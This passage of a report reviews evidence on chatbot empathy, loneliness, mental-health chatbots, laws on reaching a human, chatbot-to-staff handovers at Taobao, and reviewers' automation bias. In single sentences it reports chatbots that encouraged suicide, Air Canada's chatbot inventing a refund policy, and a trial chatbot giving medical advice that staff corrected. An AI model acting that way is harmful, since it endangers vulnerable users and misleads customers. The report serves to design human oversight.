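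Part of the chatbots' advantage probably comes from writing more. In a study of questions about plastic surgery, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored higher than the staff's, but its brief replies did not score significantly differently from the staff's. In most of the studies, professionals were also at a disadvantage because they were answering strangers. They replied to their own patients, with access to the records, in only two studies, and dermatologists outscored the chatbot in one of them.

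Most of the studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models probably write at least as warmly. The results also don't depend on comparing chatbots with busy doctors. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences and rated the AI's as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. Telling readers who had written each reply did not remove the AI's lead.

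### Whether it matters who sent the reply

Festor and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and told readers that a person or an AI had written them, regardless of who actually had. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no reliable difference. But the researchers excluded 288 of 931 participants because they could not recall their instructions. Many readers had therefore probably paid little attention to the label.

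The second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page. Advice labelled as AI scored 3.08 out of 5 for emotional empathy, compared with 3.41 for advice labelled as human, whoever had written it. It also scored lower for overall quality, at 3.60 compared with 3.91. The label had no significant effect on cognitive or motivational empathy. The actual author affected quality scores more than the label did, with GPT-4's advice scoring 4.05 and people's advice 3.46.

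Other researchers have found a broader preference for human replies. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people, labelling replies as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Festor and colleagues' summary, people perceived less empathy when they believed an AI had replied, and they were willing to wait much longer for a reply from a person.

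Adding a person to an AI's work may not make it seem more empathic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They found the "human" advice more empathic than the other two, and the "human + AI" advice no more empathic than the "AI" advice. If a company has staff check a chatbot's drafts, the replies may be more accurate, but customers who know about the checks may not find them any warmer.

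In these experiments, researchers decided whose reply people would see, but customers often have a preference. Wenger and colleagues let people choose between a deck of human replies and a deck of AI replies, and always gave them a reply from the deck they chose. Across four studies, people chose the human deck more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI deck.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went further by sometimes giving people the partner they had not chosen. Their three experiments involved 1,951 people, but the first was a survey of 250 with no conversation. In the other two, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. They then had a five-minute text chat with a randomly assigned partner, knowing whether it was an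 AI or a person. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the researchers analysed 944 of the chats.

| Chose | Got | People | How they rated the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 | Highest on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wish to continue |
| AI | Person | 258 | Lower on all four |
| Person | AI | 171 | About the same as people who got a person, but slightly more satisfied |
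| Person | Person | 157 | No better than people who had wanted an AI and got a person |

Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one were 1.22 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a person. An AI model scored the chatbot's replies in the transcripts as equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted a chatbot, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies. The table suggests that customers who want a person but get a chatbot may rate the conversation as highly as if they had got a person, at least when the person is a stranger with five minutes to talk.

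Preferences also change with experience. After the chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect in a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would discuss them with a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People could choose both. Preferences hardly changed among participants told to keep to impersonal topics.

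A five-minute chat between strangers can't show how a chatbot compares with friends, partners or therapists, who know the person's history and will still be there next week. The listeners in these experiments were also untrained, and they wrote about 15 words a turn while the AI wrote 57. The comparison is closer for customer-service agents, who are also strangers, but they can do something about the customer's problem, while the listeners could offer only sympathy. The 28-day study recorded what people said they would prefer, not whom they turned to when something went wrong.

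### Whether people are better off afterwards

A conversation can feel good without leaving a person better off. Three randomised experiments measured loneliness after weeks of chatting. One took place at the University of British Columbia and is described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The other two are reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

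| Experiment | What the chatbot group did | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC, 296 new students, two weeks | Chatted daily with a bot designed as a caring friend | Texting another student, or writing one sentence in a journal | Fell only among those who texted a student |
| Fréget and colleagues, French adults, four weeks | Had at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool | Carrying on as usual | Rose |
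| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study*, three weeks | Used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day | Playing word games | No significant change |

The Canadian experiment separates the three questions most clearly. The bot's messages showed more empathy than the students' did, and chatting with it eased negative mood more than keeping a journal. Two weeks later, though, its users were no less lonely than the journal writers. Students were more likely to respond with care when texting a person, and the lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that reducing loneliness may also require being able to give support. UBC notes that students have plenty of other company, so the result may not hold for isolated older people.

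The French result is the most worrying because the experiment was so large, with 12,365 people according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report for *Fortune*. The chatbot users enjoyed their conversations, but they ate more dinners alone, spent less time with friends and family, and became less satisfied with life. The researchers had asked them to talk to an AI every day whether or not they wanted to, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people who choose an AI get more out of it. That may explain part of the difference between this experiment and a New York pilot, also reported by Osmonbekov, in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness declined. Without a comparison group, though, that decline could have had other causes.

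Any harm may be small among people who keep using social chatbots by choice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links heavier use to lower well-being through less time spent with others in person, but the estimated effect is only −0.02.

None of these experiments involved customer complaints. A single chat about a late parcel is unlikely to make anyone lonelier, and the useful measure there is whether the customer got what they needed. But the experiments show that a satisfaction score collected at the end of a chat is a poor substitute for finding out what happened afterwards.

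### Mental health and crisis conversations

Mental health is the hardest case, because a chatbot may help people but a single bad reply may do serious harm. The best-known evidence of benefit is the 2025 trial of Therabot, a language-model chatbot built at Dartmouth College and trained on therapy dialogues written or selected by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 the chatbot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, the chatbot group received daily prompts to use it, and for another four they could continue without prompts.

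*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service commentary on the trial, reports that scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 6.13 points after four weeks in the chatbot group and by 2.63 in the waiting-list group. A fall of five points is clinically meaningful. Anxiety and concern about weight each improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more in the chatbot group. Participants rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

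The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not a therapist. Participants knew which group they were in, and people on a waiting list may improve less than people who get any kind of attention. About 27% of the participants were already in treatment. The researchers recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, which probably attracted people who were comfortable with the idea of a therapy chatbot.

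In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it had given medical advice. These staff were on the loop, so a participant might already have read a reply before staff corrected it. Because the trial tested a chatbot with human supervision, its results don't show how safe the same chatbot would be alone.

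Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total, and staff intervened about once for every 900 messages. A random sample of 300 messages would have had only about a one-in-four chance of including one that prompted an intervention, so a service has to look for signs of danger in every conversation rather than rely on random checks. The trial had only 106 users, so it also provides little evidence about rare harms.

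Designers must also decide what the chatbot should do while a person is on the way. CrisisTalk reports that one of Therabot's three safeguards for high-risk chats lets the user keep talking while the chatbot tries to offer crisis support. Ending the conversation would leave the user alone in a crisis, but continuing it is also dangerous, since Festor and colleagues cite reports of chatbots that encouraged suicide. A reasonable compromise is to let the chatbot continue but restrict it to emergency contacts and simple, pre-approved messages of support while the system alerts trained staff. A company with no such staff should show the user how to reach a crisis line and should not imply that one of its employees is coming.

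### Legal rights to a person

Recent laws deal with three different situations, and most of them require less than a member of staff taking over.

EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans taken out online. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the customer can ask for human help before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the rules from 19 June 2026. The directive gives no such right to someone in a dispute with an airline or a clothes shop.

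Illinois has gone furthest in requiring human therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for supporting work, but AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it drafts before the plan is used. Supervision like Therabot's, in which staff read replies only after the chatbot has sent them, would not appear to satisfy the act.

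New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Neither requires the operator to bring a person into the conversation, so the user still has to contact that service. California's law exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, although customers can be in crisis too.

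These are the terms as lawmakers passed them. A company should check for later amendments and other laws in each place its customers live.

### A procedure for sorting conversations

The evidence doesn't support sending every upset customer to staff. Chatbots can write replies that upset people find empathic, and transferring everyone who is upset would take too much staff time. If a company has 2,000 chats a day, a tenth of them with angry customers, and each transfer takes ten minutes, staff would spend more than 33 hours a day on those customers alone. A customer in real danger would wait in the same queue. It is better to ask four questions in order and transfer the conversation at the first "yes".

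1. Is anyone at risk? Signs of suicide, abuse, a medical emergency or a dangerous product should go to a trained person at once, ahead of every other case. The company should set a low threshold, because a needless transfer costs a few minutes and a missed one may cost a life.
2. Has the customer asked for a person? If so, the chatbot should not argue or make them ask again. The table of Shi and colleagues' results might tempt a company to ignore the request, since people who wanted a person gave the AI similar ratings. But those people were sharing an experience with a stranger, not trying to get a problem solved, and some customers have a legal right to a person. Since one conversation can shift what people prefer, the system should offer the choice each time instead of storing an old answer.
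3. Does the case need discretion? A chatbot can pay a refund that clearly falls within the rules. An exception to the rules needs someone with the authority to make it. So does an apology on the company's behalf that admits fault, which is different from saying that a delay must be frustrating.
4. Does someone have to answer for the outcome? If the customer may later appeal, complain to a regulator or go to court, a named member of staff should make the decision and be able to explain it.

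If every answer is "no", the chatbot can continue, with a visible way to reach a person throughout. The answers can change during a conversation, so the system should check them again after each message.

| Customer's message | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel? This is ridiculous." | Chatbot | Anger alone doesn't need a person |
| "I'd rather talk to someone." | Staff | Stated preference |
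| "The flowers came the day after Mum's funeral." | Chatbot at first, with an offer of a person | Staff take over if she wants more than the standard refund |
| "Your driver knocked down my wall and left." | Named member of staff | Someone must answer for the decision |
| "I can't see the point of going on." | Trained staff or a crisis line, at once | Risk to life |

People most often say that a customer needs to talk to a human when her mother has died. She may well want to, and the company should make it easy for her to ask. But if staff can offer her nothing beyond what the chatbot has already offered, a transfer only makes her wait again and tell someone else about the funeral.

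## Handing a conversation from a chatbot to a person

Reaching a person doesn't help a customer if that person arrives late, hasn't seen the conversation or has no power to fix the problem. The most detailed evidence on how handovers go wrong comes from Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent and 345 to carry on as before. The data cover 680,676 chats over 31 days, with the agent in use for the last 17.

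The agent took only standard problems, which made up about 6% of chats. Many of these were about payments. It replied to customers without waiting for approval, so its supervisors were on the loop. Each of its chats had an assigned worker who could take over at any point and then had to finish the conversation. The same workers handled all their other chats themselves.

### What triggers a handover

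A chatbot needs four triggers:

1. The customer asks for a person. The system should recognise ordinary wordings, such as "can I talk to someone".
2. The chatbot lacks the means to help. For example, a customer who began with a failed payment may go on to ask about a damaged parcel.
3. The customer shows signs of anger.
4. A supervisor decides to step in.

On Taobao, one program tracked changes in what the customer wanted and another looked for signs of frustration. Supervisors could also watch the chats and take over when they expected trouble. People took over 65% of the chatbot's conversations that the researchers analysed. Newer models probably need less help, but a company should measure its own takeover rate before deciding how many staff it can spare.

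### Speed and customer ratings at Taobao

When workers had the agent, chats of the kind it could take were 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Chats that only people could handle were 1.8% shorter and rated 0.091 points higher. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in repeat contacts, in which customers came back about the same problem within seven days. When they analysed the data by hour instead of by day, however, repeat contacts rose by 2.5 percentage points in the chats the agent could take, so the agent may have left a few more customers without a solution.

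To find out when a person's help worked, the researchers sorted the agent's chats by how they went and compared each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. The published percentages for duration are approximations that become inaccurate for large changes, so the table also gives the exact percentages.

| How the chat went | Chats | Duration, as published | Duration, exact | Repeat contacts | Rating |
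|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the program detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | 19.1% longer | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the program detected frustration or doubt | 954 | 40.8% longer | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
| The supervisor chose to take over | 1,362 | 9.5% longer | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, perhaps by chance | Down 0.524 |
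| No escalation | 3,874 | 64.6% shorter | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

Alibaba assigned workers at random, but it could not assign chats to these four groups at random. Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a human-only chat that started similarly, using twelve variables such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past ratings. However, a chat is in the emotional group only because the customer later became upset, while the matched human-only chat may have gone smoothly. Some of the upset customers would have lost patience with a person too, so the fall of 0.928 probably overstates the harm done by the agent and the late handover.

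In the chats with no escalation, this bias should make the agent look better, because the visibly difficult chats are in the other groups. Ratings still fell by 0.858. Weighted by the number of chats, this group accounts for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings, and emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Better handovers would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's style of communication, since they did not come back with the same problem more often. However, some may have given up on getting it solved. A company should therefore review a sample of the chats that nobody took over, as well as the ones that somebody did.

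### Why late handovers went badly

The researchers attribute the poor results of emotional escalations to timing and effort. Frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat, while technical alerts and supervisors' interventions came much earlier. Judging by the paper's averages, the agent and the customer had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one.

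The workers who took over then sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model scored their transcripts lower for useful questions, quality of solutions and initiative, and about the same for empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these customers as beyond help. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying after finding that their efforts make no difference.

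The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on timing. One fewer message per chat is a small difference, and after seven rounds the agent may already have collected much of the information, leaving the worker less to ask. Pay may also have played a part. The paper describes a quality bonus for chats that only people could handle, but describes pay for the other chats only in terms of how many a worker handled. The same pay applied to technical escalations, so pay alone can't explain the difference, but it gave workers little reason to persist with a difficult customer.

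Supervisors did better when they stepped in on their own judgement than after emotional escalations. The difference in repeat contacts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in ratings could be, because few customers leave one. Supervisors may have done better because they chose to enter chats they could resolve.

Even so, the results support setting the frustration alert to go off early. An unnecessary takeover takes up staff time but is unlikely to lower satisfaction much, since customers also gave low ratings to chats the agent finished alone.

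### What the person receives and what the customer hears

Wang and colleagues reproduce one chat in which a customer had paid 653 for an order and received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through without any problem, which was true but didn't help. The worker who took over asked the customer to confirm the order number, found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request, and repaid the rest. To do this quickly, a worker needs:

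- the problem in one sentence, including what the customer is asking for ("refund is 55 short");
- the order and any identity checks the customer has already passed;
- what the chatbot has tried, and what it found;
- what it has promised;
- the reason for the handover;
- the full transcript, because an automatic summary may contain mistakes.

Promises belong on the list because the company may have to keep them. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, Ivanova (2025) writes that Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot made up a refund policy, although the airline argued it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot did.

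The customer should hear who is taking over, how long the wait will be, and whether that person can see the earlier messages. A notice might read, "I'm passing you to Priya in refunds, who can see this chat. The wait is about six minutes, or she can call you at 10 tomorrow." Priya should then introduce herself, because a customer who has just had several useless replies may not believe a person has arrived. Her first message should show that she has read the chat, for example by mentioning the missing 55.

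Software suppliers, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, are building some of this into their products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The article also reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This pricing matters to a company choosing a supplier, because a supplier paid only when the chatbot finishes a conversation has a reason to make handovers rare.

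### Who answers, and how fast

A California law known as AB 1609 will set time targets from 1 January 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue that serve customers in the state, with exceptions such as hospitals providing patient care. According to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), these businesses must:

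- offer a simple way to ask for a person on every customer-service platform during regular business hours;
- try in good faith to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day;
- try in good faith to keep any later wait to 15 minutes, and all waits together to an hour;
- make clear that the chatbot is not a person if customers could reasonably be misled.

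Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each one after that. Companies do not have to guarantee that they will meet the targets. National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that commercially reasonable standards designed to meet them count as good faith, and that the law excuses delays caused by emergencies and system outages. A company could also meet the targets by answering quickly without solving customers' problems, so it should track repeat contacts as well as response times.

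A company can estimate how many staff it needs by multiplying the number of handovers per hour by the time each one takes. If 100 customers an hour need a person for nine minutes each, 15 handovers are in progress at any moment. Taobao's workers had about three chats open at once, so at that rate five people would be busy all the time. The company needs more than five because handovers come in bursts. When a payment system fails, the chatbot can't help any of the affected customers, and they all need a person in the same hour, so it helps to be able to offer callbacks.

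Since some cases need a person with the authority to make exceptions, the reason for the handover should decide which team receives the chat.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Taobao's workers supervised the chatbot while handling their own chats. Wang and colleagues compare this mixed role with an alternative in which some workers only supervise. These specialists might notice frustration sooner and step in more willingly. But they could become less familiar with customers' ordinary problems, and they would spend their days with people the chatbot had failed to help. The experiment tested only the mixed role, so the benefits of specialists are speculative.

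Ratings were 0.091 points higher for chats that only people could handle, which supports mixed roles. Workers with the agent switched away from those chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to something else. This is a plausible explanation for the higher ratings, but six seconds is only about 3% of the usual time away, and each worker supervised only about 38 of the agent's chats in 17 days. The gain needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

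If the gain is real, the better arrangement depends on how much of the work the chatbot does. At Taobao, the small gain applied to 94% of chats and the larger loss to 6%, so specialists would have added less to the average rating than the mixed role did, even if they had prevented the whole loss. If both effects stayed the same size, the loss would outweigh the gain once the chatbot took more than about 18% of chats. Many companies' chatbots already take more than that. A reasonable compromise is for workers to take turns supervising for a few hours, then return to ordinary chats.

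### Closing the case and learning from it

Once a worker has taken over, they should keep the case until the customer confirms the problem is solved or the company has explained why it can't be. Sending the customer back to the chatbot before then risks starting the process again. The worker should then record the real problem, the solution, and whether the chatbot could have provided it.

Those records are useful for improving the system:

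1. Count the commonest reasons for handover. If 200 customers a week need a person because the chatbot can't change a delivery address, the company can give it that ability.
2. Check the timing of the alerts. Reviewers can read a sample of chats, mark the message where the customer first sounded frustrated, and compare it with the moment the alert went off.
3. Contact some customers a week later, including some whom the chatbot served alone, to ask whether the problem is solved.

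A company should be careful about judging a chatbot by how few conversations it hands over, because that number also falls when customers can't find out how to reach a person.

### Companies that brought people back

The Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova reports that the new scheme to provide human agents had only two freelancers at that point, and that Klarna still called itself "AI-first".

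Klarna's own figures don't indicate that its chatbot had failed. Its customer service cost per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, and the company said satisfaction had held steady (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). Quarterly spending on customer service and operations still rose from $42 million to $50 million, but revenue grew faster, by 26%.

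Klarna also described satisfaction with the chatbot as "on-par" with satisfaction with its staff, but an average like that compares ratings for the chatbot's easy questions with ratings for the staff's hard ones. Taobao compared similar chats and found a clear fall in satisfaction. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and a chatbot that couldn't handle complicated questions.

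In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced the number of phone calls. *WIN*, an account by the Finance Sector Union, which fought the cuts, describes rising call numbers, overtime, and team leaders answering phones. Within weeks, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". A company can avoid this mistake by watching call numbers for several months, including its busiest season, before it cuts jobs.

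Nobody knows how common such reversals are. Companies don't always announce them, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, an Associated Press story published by KSL.

### Signs of a failing handover

Most of the warning signs are visible in a company's own records.

| Sign | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have to repeat themselves | Count handovers in which staff ask for something already in the chat | The information that staff receive |
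| Long waits | Measure from the customer's first request, and include people who left before anyone answered | Staff numbers at busy times; offers to call back |
| A hidden route to a person | Count the messages between asking for a person and reaching one; have testers try it | A visible button, and more wordings that the chatbot recognises |
| Staff left with only angry customers | Compare the share of upset customers in each worker's chats from month to month | Mixed work, and lower targets for difficult chats |

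An analysis for the California Assembly of an early version of AB 1609 called an endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory." Such a loop can look like success in the records, because a customer who gives up may count as one the chatbot served without human help.

Staff can end up with a larger share of angry customers even if customers are no angrier than before. Suppose one customer in ten is angry, and the chatbot resolves 80% of the calm chats but only 20% of the angry ones. Of every 100 customers, staff then receive 18 who are calm and 8 who are angry, so 31% of the customers they deal with are angry. If the company keeps its old target for chats per hour, staff will have the same time for each customer even though the customers are harder to help on average.

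## Testing whether a reviewer catches errors

A company usually hears about a bad handover because customers complain. But when a reviewer approves a wrong output, the record looks the same as it would for a correct approval. To find out how often this happens, the company has to give reviewers cases whose right answers it already knows.

### Comparing the person, the machine and the two together

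The basic test uses one set of cases in three conditions. People judge the cases without help, the machine judges them on its own, and people judge them with the machine's output in front of them. The aided and unaided judgments should come from different people, or from the same people with enough time in between to forget the cases.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two such tests by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people looked for fake hotel reviews and classified photographs of birds. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4.

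| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis of written cases, median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In the hotel study, people using the machine did better than people alone but did not beat the machine alone, so whether the result is a success depends on the standard. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two possible standards: people using the machine should outperform the machine, or they should do at least as well as people working unaided. The first is right for work that the machine could do by itself, since a reviewer who lowers its accuracy is a waste of money. The second suits work in which the law or professional ethics requires a person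 to decide anyway. An organisation should choose its standard before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one it has met.

Vaccaro and colleagues add that average accuracy may be the wrong measure where rare errors have severe consequences. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if they stop the few mistakes that could kill someone, so a test should score serious errors separately.

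Overall accuracy also hides the catch rate. In a task with two possible answers,

accuracy together = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *f*) + *e* × *h*

where *e*, *h* and *f* are the error rate, the catch rate and the share of correct outputs overturned, as in the cost formula for review. The reviewer improves on the machine only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer overturns just 1% of the correct ones, the reviewer must catch more than 49% of the errors to improve accuracy at all.

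### Reviewing a machine that gets worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice a diagnostic AI breaking down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a visual display of each sound. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations for the experiment. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the display and the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

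Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Researchers call this second arrangement cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before the AI's recommendation can influence them.

Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided people. The researchers measured unaided accuracy from the first answers of the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Those first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the AI was leading people away from right answers.

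Since the AI was always wrong in the last block, the 58% score is also the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that participants caught. Guessing would have scored 50% and always contradicting the AI would have scored 100%. The catch rate in the first block is unknown, but participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations.

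Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among participants who answered first, confidence in their own answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although their answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the AI.

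Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, the group that did so scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The evidence that it did harm is weaker. The pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant, but scores varied so much that a gap this large in a single block would arise by chance roughly 9% of the time.

The experiment has several other limits:

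- The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part, although the steady accuracy of the unaided answers makes this unlikely to explain much.
- The last block changed two things at once, so nobody can tell whether the useless advice or the mismatched display mattered more.
- Almost half the participants had no professional experience.
- They judged recordings in a quiet room, without a patient to examine or a queue outside the door.
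- An AI that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is an extreme failure. A slower or intermittent one would probably be harder to notice.

### Following wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how radiologists respond to individual wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of breast findings, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

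| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment had no unaided condition, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Sánchez adds that the error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

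*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did compare readings with and without AI, though for a different task. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans both ways. Some scans showed harmless features that the AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both ways. Experience thus seemed to protect readers fully in this small group, whereas it only partly protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

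People can also be misled when a machine fails to raise an alarm. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A test with only false alarms would not reveal this problem, so tests should also include cases in which the machine wrongly found nothing.

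### What many experiments show on average

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which would explain the difference between the bird and hotel results.

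Humans and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, and 0.19 better on creative tasks. The creative gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In a more recent intensive care study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated written explanations for end-of-life care. About 85% of the AI drafts that doctors had revised scored at least 4 for medical validity, compared with 65% of explanations written by doctors alone and 53% by AI alone.

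The average loss may depend on which experiments the analysis includes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023. A larger, later review did find a loss. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone, and excluding the most unusual of these reduced the loss to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain, but both reviews found an average loss, and they have almost no papers in common.

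### Why AI still helped in Swedish breast screening

The largest test of people working with AI looks much more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and helped them find suspicious areas.

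Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Either way, it cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Sánchez, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

In these percentages, a cancer counts as missed if it was diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, so it found 80.5% of the total. Without AI, it found 5.0 and missed 1.76. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the fall in missed cancers was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

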